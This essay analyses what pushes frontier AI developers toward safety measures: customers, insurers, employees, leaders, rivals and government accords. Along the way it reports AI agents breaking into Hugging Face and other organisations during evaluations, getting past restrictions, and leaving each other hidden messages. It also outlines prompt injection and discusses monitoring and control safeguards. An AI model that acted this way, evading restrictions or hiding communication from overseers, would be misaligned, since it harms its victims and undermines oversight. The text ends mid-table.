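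This is the best-documented case of customers changing what a frontier developer does, and it counts as a training change. But it protects the customers' secrets and does not affect how dangerous a model is. Customers' wish for privacy can also weaken monitoring. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use, which may include customers' requests and the model's answers, for up to 30 days to detect misuse. A customer that negotiates a shorter period leaves OpenAI less to examine if signs of misuse appear later.

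### Certificates and hidden instructions

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company has to show that it assesses risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews its own procedures. The standard sets no maximum level of risk for a model. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an auditor had certified it under the standard. About fifteen months later, its models began breaking into outside organisations during evaluations. Certification may have improved the company's procedures, but a buyer who took it as evidence of secure test environments would have been wrong.

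Buyers of agents worry more specifically about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page. An agent with access to a company's files might obey and send them to the attacker. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, offering it first to business, health and education customers. Among other restrictions, it limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that an agent can't leak data through a live request. OpenAI later moved to training its models on stored pages too, though no customer is known to have asked for this.

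### What insurers add

Some insurers have declined to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the loss with the policyholder, who may become more careful, but it doesn't specify any safeguard. Insurers can specify safeguards by tying a policy to an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in July 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and offers insurance alongside certification.

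Insurers set prices from past losses, and there are few cases of an agent attacking a stranger's systems. Insurers are also likely to look first at how a policyholder uses its agents. In *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects insurers, customers and boards to ask the same questions after an incident, including who authorised the agent and what logs exist. A company can answer those questions without knowing how the developer trained the model.

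Developers also use contracts to limit their liability to customers. Financial Express' *AI cyber risks ‘went up 10-fold’ after Anthropic’s Mythos, JPMorgan CEO says* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that these limits might not be "enforceable or adequate" if customers sued over the actions of agents. If courts set the limits aside, a developer's losses would grow, and so would its need for insurance. An insurer could then require information about the developer's training and testing before offering cover. No developer is known to have changed its internal safeguards for this reason.

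### What buyers wanted after July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face gave business customers a reason to ask for more. In *“Rogue” AI Agents*, the law firm Hunton advises them to find out what an agent can access, whether it can run code, and how quickly someone can shut it down. It also suggests contract terms, most of which would protect the buyer's own installation but do little about a model the developer is still training.

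| Term the buyer seeks | Kind of measure | Would it cover a model in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach, and human approval of sensitive actions | Access limits | No |
| Logs and a fast shutdown | Monitoring | No |
| Notice of security incidents | Disclosure | Only if the contract includes incidents in research |
| Notice of changes to the model | Disclosure | Only when the new model is about to reach the buyer |
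| A right to audit | Outside review | Only if auditors can inspect research systems |
| Liability for unauthorised actions | None directly, but raises the developer's possible loss | Indirectly, if poor training leads to claims |

A law firm's advice shows what buyers might request but is weak evidence of what developers accept. What banks did is better evidence. In November 2026 Reuters reported, in an article Hindustan Times published as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, that several large and mid-sized American banks had set up teams to study how OpenAI's models got past their restrictions. The banks then limited their own agents' access and working time, and kept passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach. They were also reviewing ways to disconnect a faulty agent and testing how to continue work such as loan processing without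 it.

The banks therefore spent money on the safety of their own systems. The article mentions no demand that OpenAI or any other developer change how it trains or tests models. One anonymous source did say that the break-in made banks more hesitant to adopt the newest models. Lost or delayed sales could make a developer more willing to adopt safety measures even if no customer demanded them, but one anonymous source is weak evidence of how much business was at stake.

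Banks also had to satisfy their regulators. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators were asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down AI agents. Some apparent customer demand may therefore be regulation that customers pass on to developers.

Security advisers are encouraging customers to set up their own controls. TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident* quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, as saying that "guardrails are etiquette, and access control is law". He meant that a company should restrict what an agent can reach and not rely on the safeguards a developer builds into the model. This is good advice, but it may reduce the pressure on the developer that caused the problem,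 because customers that have protected themselves have less reason to demand better safeguards.

Other firms can also sell the missing protection. McLaughlin's *Rubrik Tests ‘Undo Button’ for Malfunctioning AI Agents* reports that many chief information officers hesitate to trust agents with critical operations, and that the security company Rubrik is adapting its recovery tools to reverse an agent's mistakes. Major US banks are instead blocking customers' third-party agents from moving money, and the broker Charles Schwab is leaning towards letting them only read account data, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. Besides safety, the banks have a commercial motive, because an agent could move a customer's idle cash to a rival that pays more interest.

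### Safeguards on models nobody has bought

There is little evidence that customers have changed a frontier developer's internal safety practices. No known contract required OpenAI to make its costly changes to training and testing in 2026. OpenAI is not charging customers for its new monitoring, so whether they would pay for it is untested.

Large companies have a reason to care about models they never buy, because attackers can use those models against them. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said in October that AI risks had risen tenfold since Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. He had already begun rallying other large companies around shared safeguards in August, according to *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026). In November, JPMorgan, General Motors and Pfizer asked for a bigger say in AI policy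 (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*).

A group like this could overcome the weakness of separate buyers, each of whom would have to give up a good product while everyone shared the benefit. So far its members are known to have sought influence over policy. They could use their purchasing power by agreeing not to buy from any developer that lacked a particular safeguard, but they have not announced such an agreement.

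The most direct demand about OpenAI's internal work came from Hugging Face, a victim of its rogue agents. In July, Hugging Face's CEO, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release its full records of the agents and to give $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026). OpenAI had not agreed to either request when Shah wrote, but it met Delangue and promised a technical report, which it published in August. The public incident contributed at least as much to that report as any business relationship did.

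### When the customer wants fewer limits

Customers can also push against safeguards. When Hugging Face staff investigating the July attack asked a leading American model for help, it refused to process the malicious code. They turned to GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, as Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks* reports. A security team that loses time this way has a good reason to choose a less restricted product.

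The US Defense Department made a much larger demand of Anthropic in September 2025, when it insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". It had been using the model since March under a special usage policy, and had signed a $200 million contract in July. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Before the department's final decision, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to unrestricted use, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

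In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

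An appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk of an overly constrained model shutting down during a military operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that its motives did not matter under this law. The surviving designation keeps Claude out of Defense Department work, including contractors' work, but not out of the rest of the government.

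Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation was still in force then.

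The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic says it had given up everything except the two restrictions. The appeals court ruled against Anthropic, but its description of the refusal is closer to the company's account.

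It is also unclear why the department could not accept those two limits. OpenAI says its own defence contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's wording may differ from Anthropic's in ways that matter, or the department may have objected more to Anthropic's public defiance than to the limits. The San Francisco ruling favours the second explanation, but the Washington ruling rejects it.

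If the petition is accurate, one large customer persuaded Anthropic to abandon most of its restrictions on military use. No business buyer is known to have obtained as large a change toward more safety. But the same customer couldn't remove the last two restrictions, even with a penalty that Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a claim that helps its case in court. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, while the penalty was in force, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

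## The case that staff and leaders decide

Some people who work in or write about AI companies think most safety measures happen because leaders believe in them or because employees whom the company can't easily replace insist on them. Anthropic's decision to keep its last two restrictions on military use is hard to explain by money alone. Another company might have signed under the same threat, and Dario Amodei's convictions are probably part of the reason Anthropic didn't.

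On this view, the most important terms in the first section's rule are the leaders' own estimates of harm and the penalty S that employees impose when they threaten to leave. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will conclude that they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. He thinks objections from staff, journalists and advocates have achieved a lot with modest effort.

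### Ten insiders at an indifferent company

Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* is about what employees could do without their leaders' support. In his scenario, the company occasionally mentions AI risk, but its leaders don't take seriously the possibility that a model might work against them, while ten employees do. These employees can collect concrete evidence of the danger, which might persuade others. They can also build safeguards that make a model less likely to escape, and do research towards a model that people could trust with more of the work.

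The ten have little political capital, so they will keep their jobs only as long as letting them carry on is easier than firing them. Their measures therefore have to be inexpensive and easy for other teams to comply with, though the ten could still build a complicated monitor if they ran it and read its alerts themselves. Shlegeris also expects there to be far more worried people outside the company than inside, and he wants those outside to develop techniques the ten could use.

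Rohin Shah questioned the whole scenario, mainly because he thought almost any useful measure makes someone else's work harder. The critics also thought 3% of the company's computing power was too generous. Greenblatt, who helped develop the idea, had started from headcount: ten people out of about a thousand researchers is 1%. He argued for more because much of what the ten wanted, such as monitoring how staff use models, would look reasonable to colleagues who didn't share their fears. Shah also started at 1% but went down to 0.3%, reasoning that safety researchers don't usually run the largest experiments and that somebody would already be doing their projects if they were as useful to the company as other work.

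Another commenter compared the 3% with OpenAI's 2023 promise to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The commenter said OpenAI later withdrew that support. If a developer's computing power has grown tenfold since, 3% of the new total equals 30% of the old one. The ten would then get more from indifferent leaders than OpenAI had promised to a team it was publicly promoting.

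The ten might also not know what to fix. One commenter worried that companies would keep teams' work secret from one another, so a safety team would have to persuade someone in each team to do its checking. Shah answered that teams could be uninformed about each other's work without deliberate secrecy, because information spreads poorly in a fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless managers work hard to share it.

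Shlegeris conceded that some of the ten would need hustle and political savvy, which he considers unusual among safety researchers. But he thought Shah was generalising from Google, where production systems are more complicated than at most companies. Shlegeris was also thinking mostly of models that a company uses internally. Shah accepted that Google might have shaped his view too much, but would still bet that most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would recognise the problem with information.

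Events at OpenAI have since supported Shah on this point. One team noticed in May 2026 that agents were leaving each other messages, but the leaders who handled July's outage didn't know about the messages. These events support Shlegeris less, because the monitoring OpenAI adopted that summer delayed jobs and used a lot of computing power, so ten people could not have imposed it without disrupting other people's work.

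Shlegeris himself has become less keen on the idea. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he still expects a few people using techniques that demand little of the company to reduce some of the risk, but he now puts more weight on getting companies to make bigger sacrifices. Employees could help by bargaining. Someone who threatens to quit can name the change that would make them stay, and a well-informed employee will choose whatever does the most for safety for a given sacrifice by the company. Staff can also see whether the company keeps the agreement, because they work there.

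Bargaining works less well if many employees are unhappy but few have studied the problem. The company can then look for the easiest way to calm them, which may do little for safety.

### Google and the weapons pledge

Google's staff won the best-known victory of this kind before frontier AI companies took their present form. In March 2018 the press reported that Google was helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned.

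On 1 June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Six days later it published its AI Principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. No model had failed, no law required the change, and the customer wanted the opposite, so staff pressure, helped by press coverage, is the best explanation.

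Google gave up relatively little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although managers hoped it would lead to much larger ones. The company also kept the right to work with the military in other areas, so the signers didn't get the broad promise they wanted.

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI as reasons for the new principles. No staff revolt forced the company to restore the pledge. Protest had become riskier by then, because Google had fired dozens of employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

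The same question arose again in early 2026, when the Defense Department was demanding that Anthropic drop its restrictions. Employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI.

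TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* noted that both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI did sign defence contracts, but if they contain the limits it describes, the employees who signed the letter got much of what they asked OpenAI for. It's hard to tell how much the letter contributed, because OpenAI's leaders may have wanted those terms anyway, and two OpenAI researchers also publicly criticised the company's deal.

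### The right to criticise

Staff have been most successful when they asked for protection for themselves. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was making departing employees choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risking shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

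Sam Altman apologised the day after the report. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise and would not take their shares. The company's lawyers could do this by sending letters, without using computing power or delaying a model. It still had a downside for OpenAI, because several former employees went on to become prominent critics. OpenAI's embarrassment seems to have influenced Anthropic, which said that July that it had begun removing similar clauses from its standard severance agreements at the start of June.

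On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Robins-Early in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. The Hill reported that six stayed anonymous. The signers asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, support a culture of open criticism, let staff report concerns anonymously, and protect employees who went public after internal channels had failed.

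No frontier developer is known to have accepted the whole list. California's SB 53, which took effect nineteen months after the letter, gave whistleblowers some protection. The letter may have helped make the case for that law, but the only clause companies dropped quickly was the one that had already embarrassed them.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The first day's list had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, had coined the word "pacing" so that people could discuss controlling the speed of AI development without calling for a pause.

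The signers warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow development across the industry, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

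The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both companies then endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an approving commentary by Zvi, reproduces an estimate of the share of each company's staff that had signed by that evening.

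| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because not everyone listed on LinkedIn still works for the company. A small share of a workforce can also include a large share of its leading researchers, and Zvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. But more than nine in ten employees at each company had not signed, and a chief executive who signs a petition isn't under pressure from it. The statement is better evidence that leaders and staff already agreed about the danger than that staff had forced their leaders to do anything.

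Endorsing it also required little of the companies, since the signers had addressed the government. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards smarter-than-human AI as likely to kill everyone, called the wording "softpedaling". He objected that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while many signers had human extinction in mind. Zvi accepts that the ambiguity was deliberate and defends it, arguing that a blunter text would have attracted fewer signers.

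The campaign shifted what leaders said in public. The day after publication, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay with almost the same title as the statement, and Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Keeping that promise would place a real burden on OpenAI. But the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed the same people in the same weeks, and it may explain much of the shift.

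### The warnings executives turned down

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, The New York Times, 2026) reports the most damaging evidence against staff influence. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said that no further security protocols followed.

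Drew Pusateri, the OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety and took security concerns seriously. He said it had internal channels for reporting safety problems and was strengthening security in research and testing. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster". In the reply as the newspaper reported it, he did not deny the exchange of emails.

The reporters saw the emails, which makes their account stronger than one based on an anonymous source's memory. But the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the two employees' word. The New York Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, though the lawsuit doesn't make the emails less authentic. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the emails and listing what it did next.

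The employees' warning reached people with the authority to act, so poor communication can't explain this refusal, though it might explain why nobody acted on the agents' messages in May. The warning also concerned the right weakness, since OpenAI's monitors did not cover the hacking tests in July. Monitoring those tests properly would have risked delaying a release. The company extended its monitoring after the attack, so the employees had identified a useful measure but could not get it adopted.

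Other employees told The New York Times that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, while Altman was not closely involved. When the security firm Hacktron showed in July that it could break into OpenAI's systems, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

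This counts against the idea that informed employees can get what they ask for, but it fits well with the idea that leaders decide. OpenAI's safeguards depended on a couple of executives, who wanted the release on time.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

Commenters on Shlegeris's scenario had also raised the danger that managers would come to see people worried about AI as troublemakers. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on measures that outsiders were asking for. Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the July attack, Wang co-led the work on safety cases, and Balesni was trying to get developers to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable.

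OpenAI's reasons remain unclear. Wiblin reports that the company gave Korbak, Wang and Balesni each a different reason, and later alleged a more serious breach of trust without saying what it was. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking information to the press and say they worked with outsiders as their jobs required. Wang says she once opened an executive's email by accident, through access she had asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes. Their account naturally favours them, but OpenAI has published nothing that would let outsiders check it.

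The dismissals could matter even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, because nobody knew what the company now considered acceptable. Fear like this can keep warnings from reaching executives. It would also weaken outside review, which depends on employees who are willing to explain what an evaluator is looking at.

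They also asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon the promised access for evaluators. OpenAI went ahead with a version of it in November, which Zvi, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded evaluators". That is evidence against a complete retreat, although by then OpenAI had also signed the White House Accord, so its employees were not the only people it had to satisfy.

### When the leaders change

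Replacing a leader can change a company's decisions even if nobody changes their mind. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and said he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for a few days, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. But two of the directors who voted for the dismissal, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were known for their concern about AI risk.

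More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, over 90%, threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. By comparison, 3.3% had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by its first evening. Altman was back as chief executive within five days, and Toner and McCauley, who might have restrained him, lost their board seats. It was the most powerful staff action in the industry's history. Employees also had a financial reason to act, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Staff power doesn't necessarily favour safety, and it is greatest when employees are fighting for something else.

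In May 2024 OpenAI lost the two leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, left without publicly criticizing the company. Jan Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team. Eleven days after Leike's post, the board created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. In September Altman left the committee, and it became an independent body with the power to delay releases, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

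The departures therefore seem to have made OpenAI less willing to spend on one kind of research and more willing to accept formal oversight. It isn't clear that the oversight has constrained the company much. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held back a model. The committee existed when the two employees' warnings about monitoring reached executives in 2026, but it is not known to have heard about the warnings.

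CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety team, including its head of product safety, had announced their departures in the weeks before the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. It also reported that Elon Musk, the chief executive, had pushed back against restrictions on Grok. The departures may have weakened xAI's safeguards, or they may have been a sign that the company already placed little value on them. Musk was still in charge when xAI tightened the limits under pressure from the public and regulators, so his reluctance may have delayed the measure but didn't prevent it.

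Examples of a new chief executive making a reluctant frontier developer more careful are harder to find. The nearest case is a new company. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements that included how to approach safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Two years later Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, and OpenAI and others followed with their own. The founders could act on their beliefs because they no longer had to persuade anybody above them. But they also created a strong new competitor to OpenAI, so both companies had more to lose from delay.

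The largest rise in willingness so far came without a change in leadership. Altman and Brockman ran OpenAI when executives prioritized the release schedule over monitoring, months before the July attack, and they still ran it in September, when the company paused training of its most advanced models. Leaders' preferences can explain why two companies respond differently to similar events, but not why one company changed so sharply, unless its leaders learned something.

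### What staff can bargain for

Employees have won protections for themselves, limits on particular contracts, and public statements from their leaders. An executive can grant any of these with a signature, and none of them slows a training run. Companies have also changed their public positions after outside critics objected. In 2026, according to Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden many state AI laws and made it hard for the government to halt dangerous training. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. But Wiblin saw no sign that the new version would let states stop a model, the power he considered most important.

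Staff haven't been shown to win costly monitoring or a long delay on their own, though Anthropic may turn out to be an exception. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed by late November that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in this industry. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so he may have agreed with his staff before they pressed him. Greenblatt's doubts about the influence of ordinary Anthropic employees therefore still stand.

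Employees' strongest threat is to quit together, but they have rarely used it for safety. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, the best researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable. Even at $10 million each, losing a dozen would cost a company $120 million, more than a hundred times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. Most safety staff who have quit did so one at a time, and once gone they could no longer threaten to leave. Shlegeris says those he has spoken to mostly left because the work was unpleasant and they expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advises safety staff to stay at companies that have few of them, but not at Anthropic, where others could take over the work.

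Astral Codex Ten proposes that employees organise and make demands together. American law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, even without a recognised union. Several safety demands could qualify, including whistleblower protection and enough staff for safety teams. Workers who struck over a purely political demand would lose their protection against dismissal, but a company might still hesitate to fire dozens of leading researchers at once. The Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees. No strike over safety at a frontier developer is known, so nobody has tested how much organised employees could obtain.

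Organised employees might also make a promise that their leaders can't. Suppose OpenAI's executives wanted to build a model whose reasoning people could no longer read, because they feared Anthropic would do it first. Employees at both companies could remove that fear by agreeing to refuse the work. The proposal's author admits that such a deal might be borderline legal, and that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build the model.

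## The case that rivals set the limit

Some people think fear of being overtaken by a rival explains most of what AI companies do about safety. In their view, a company adopts the measures its rivals have adopted and refuses any that would let a rival pull ahead, so the least careful serious competitor limits how careful everyone else can be.

In the first section's rule, rivals mainly affect D, the harm from falling behind, but they can change the other terms too. The first company to adopt a measure shows that it is feasible and may publish how it works, which lowers C for everyone else. Its adoption also makes companies that have not adopted the measure look worse to staff and customers, which raises S.

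Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done it, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Anthropic's rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

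Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi's larger objection is that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safeguards. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the best current safeguards are nearly good enough. Amodei believes they are, but Zvi doesn't.

A developer that releases a powerful model with few safeguards makes it harder for its rivals to be cautious. Those rivals' executives can also argue that their own caution no longer makes much difference, because anyone who wants to do harm can use the other model.

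### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

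According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Some of them were revising an existing framework, so fewer than 12 were new adopters.

The dates fit the idea that companies copy each other, but OpenAI's text is better evidence. In the footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled those in Anthropic's updated policy. It also said Meta's framework had helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

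But governments had set a date by which the companies had to publish. Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI released *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which reported its progress on the promises it had made at Seoul and at the earlier summit at Bletchley Park. Copying probably explains much of the frameworks' content and some of the early adoption. For a company like Meta, which had no framework until February 2025, the Seoul promise explains adoption at least as well.

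A framework is also easy to copy. It takes staff time to write, but each company chooses its own thresholds, so publishing one needn't slow development. Joining the Frontier Model Forum needn't slow development either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set it up in July 2023 to share safety practices, and Meta and Amazon joined later. The forum has published technical guidance and helped create a $10 million research fund, a small sum for companies of this size.

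Rivals have occasionally gone further. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of the other's public models, and both relaxed some safeguards for the tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, and that both companies' models struggled with sycophancy. Letting a competitor publish unflattering results was a real concession, but the tests covered models that customers could already use, so neither company had to reveal what it was developing.

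### A promise to admit outside evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing access to a company's internal models, systems and staff. They are a better test of the view, because letting them see unreleased models and internal records could expose the company's secrets.

Earlier testers had much less access. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could use the model, including a version without guardrails, and read its raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

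On 12 September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". He said in his announcement, reproduced in the Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), that they would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Altman replied the same day that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same", as quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. This is a clear case of one company following another, although OpenAI didn't have to give anything up that day to make the promise.

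Governments then became involved again. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
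- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The one-page Accord is not enforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the Accord's terms as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method.

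### What the evaluators got

Anthropic announced its first agreement on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's promise. That same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

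OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers, Goodfire specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and Transluce examines how well developers' own tests work. METR was already working with Anthropic. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's terms at length, and the table compares them with Anthropic's. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training.

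| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
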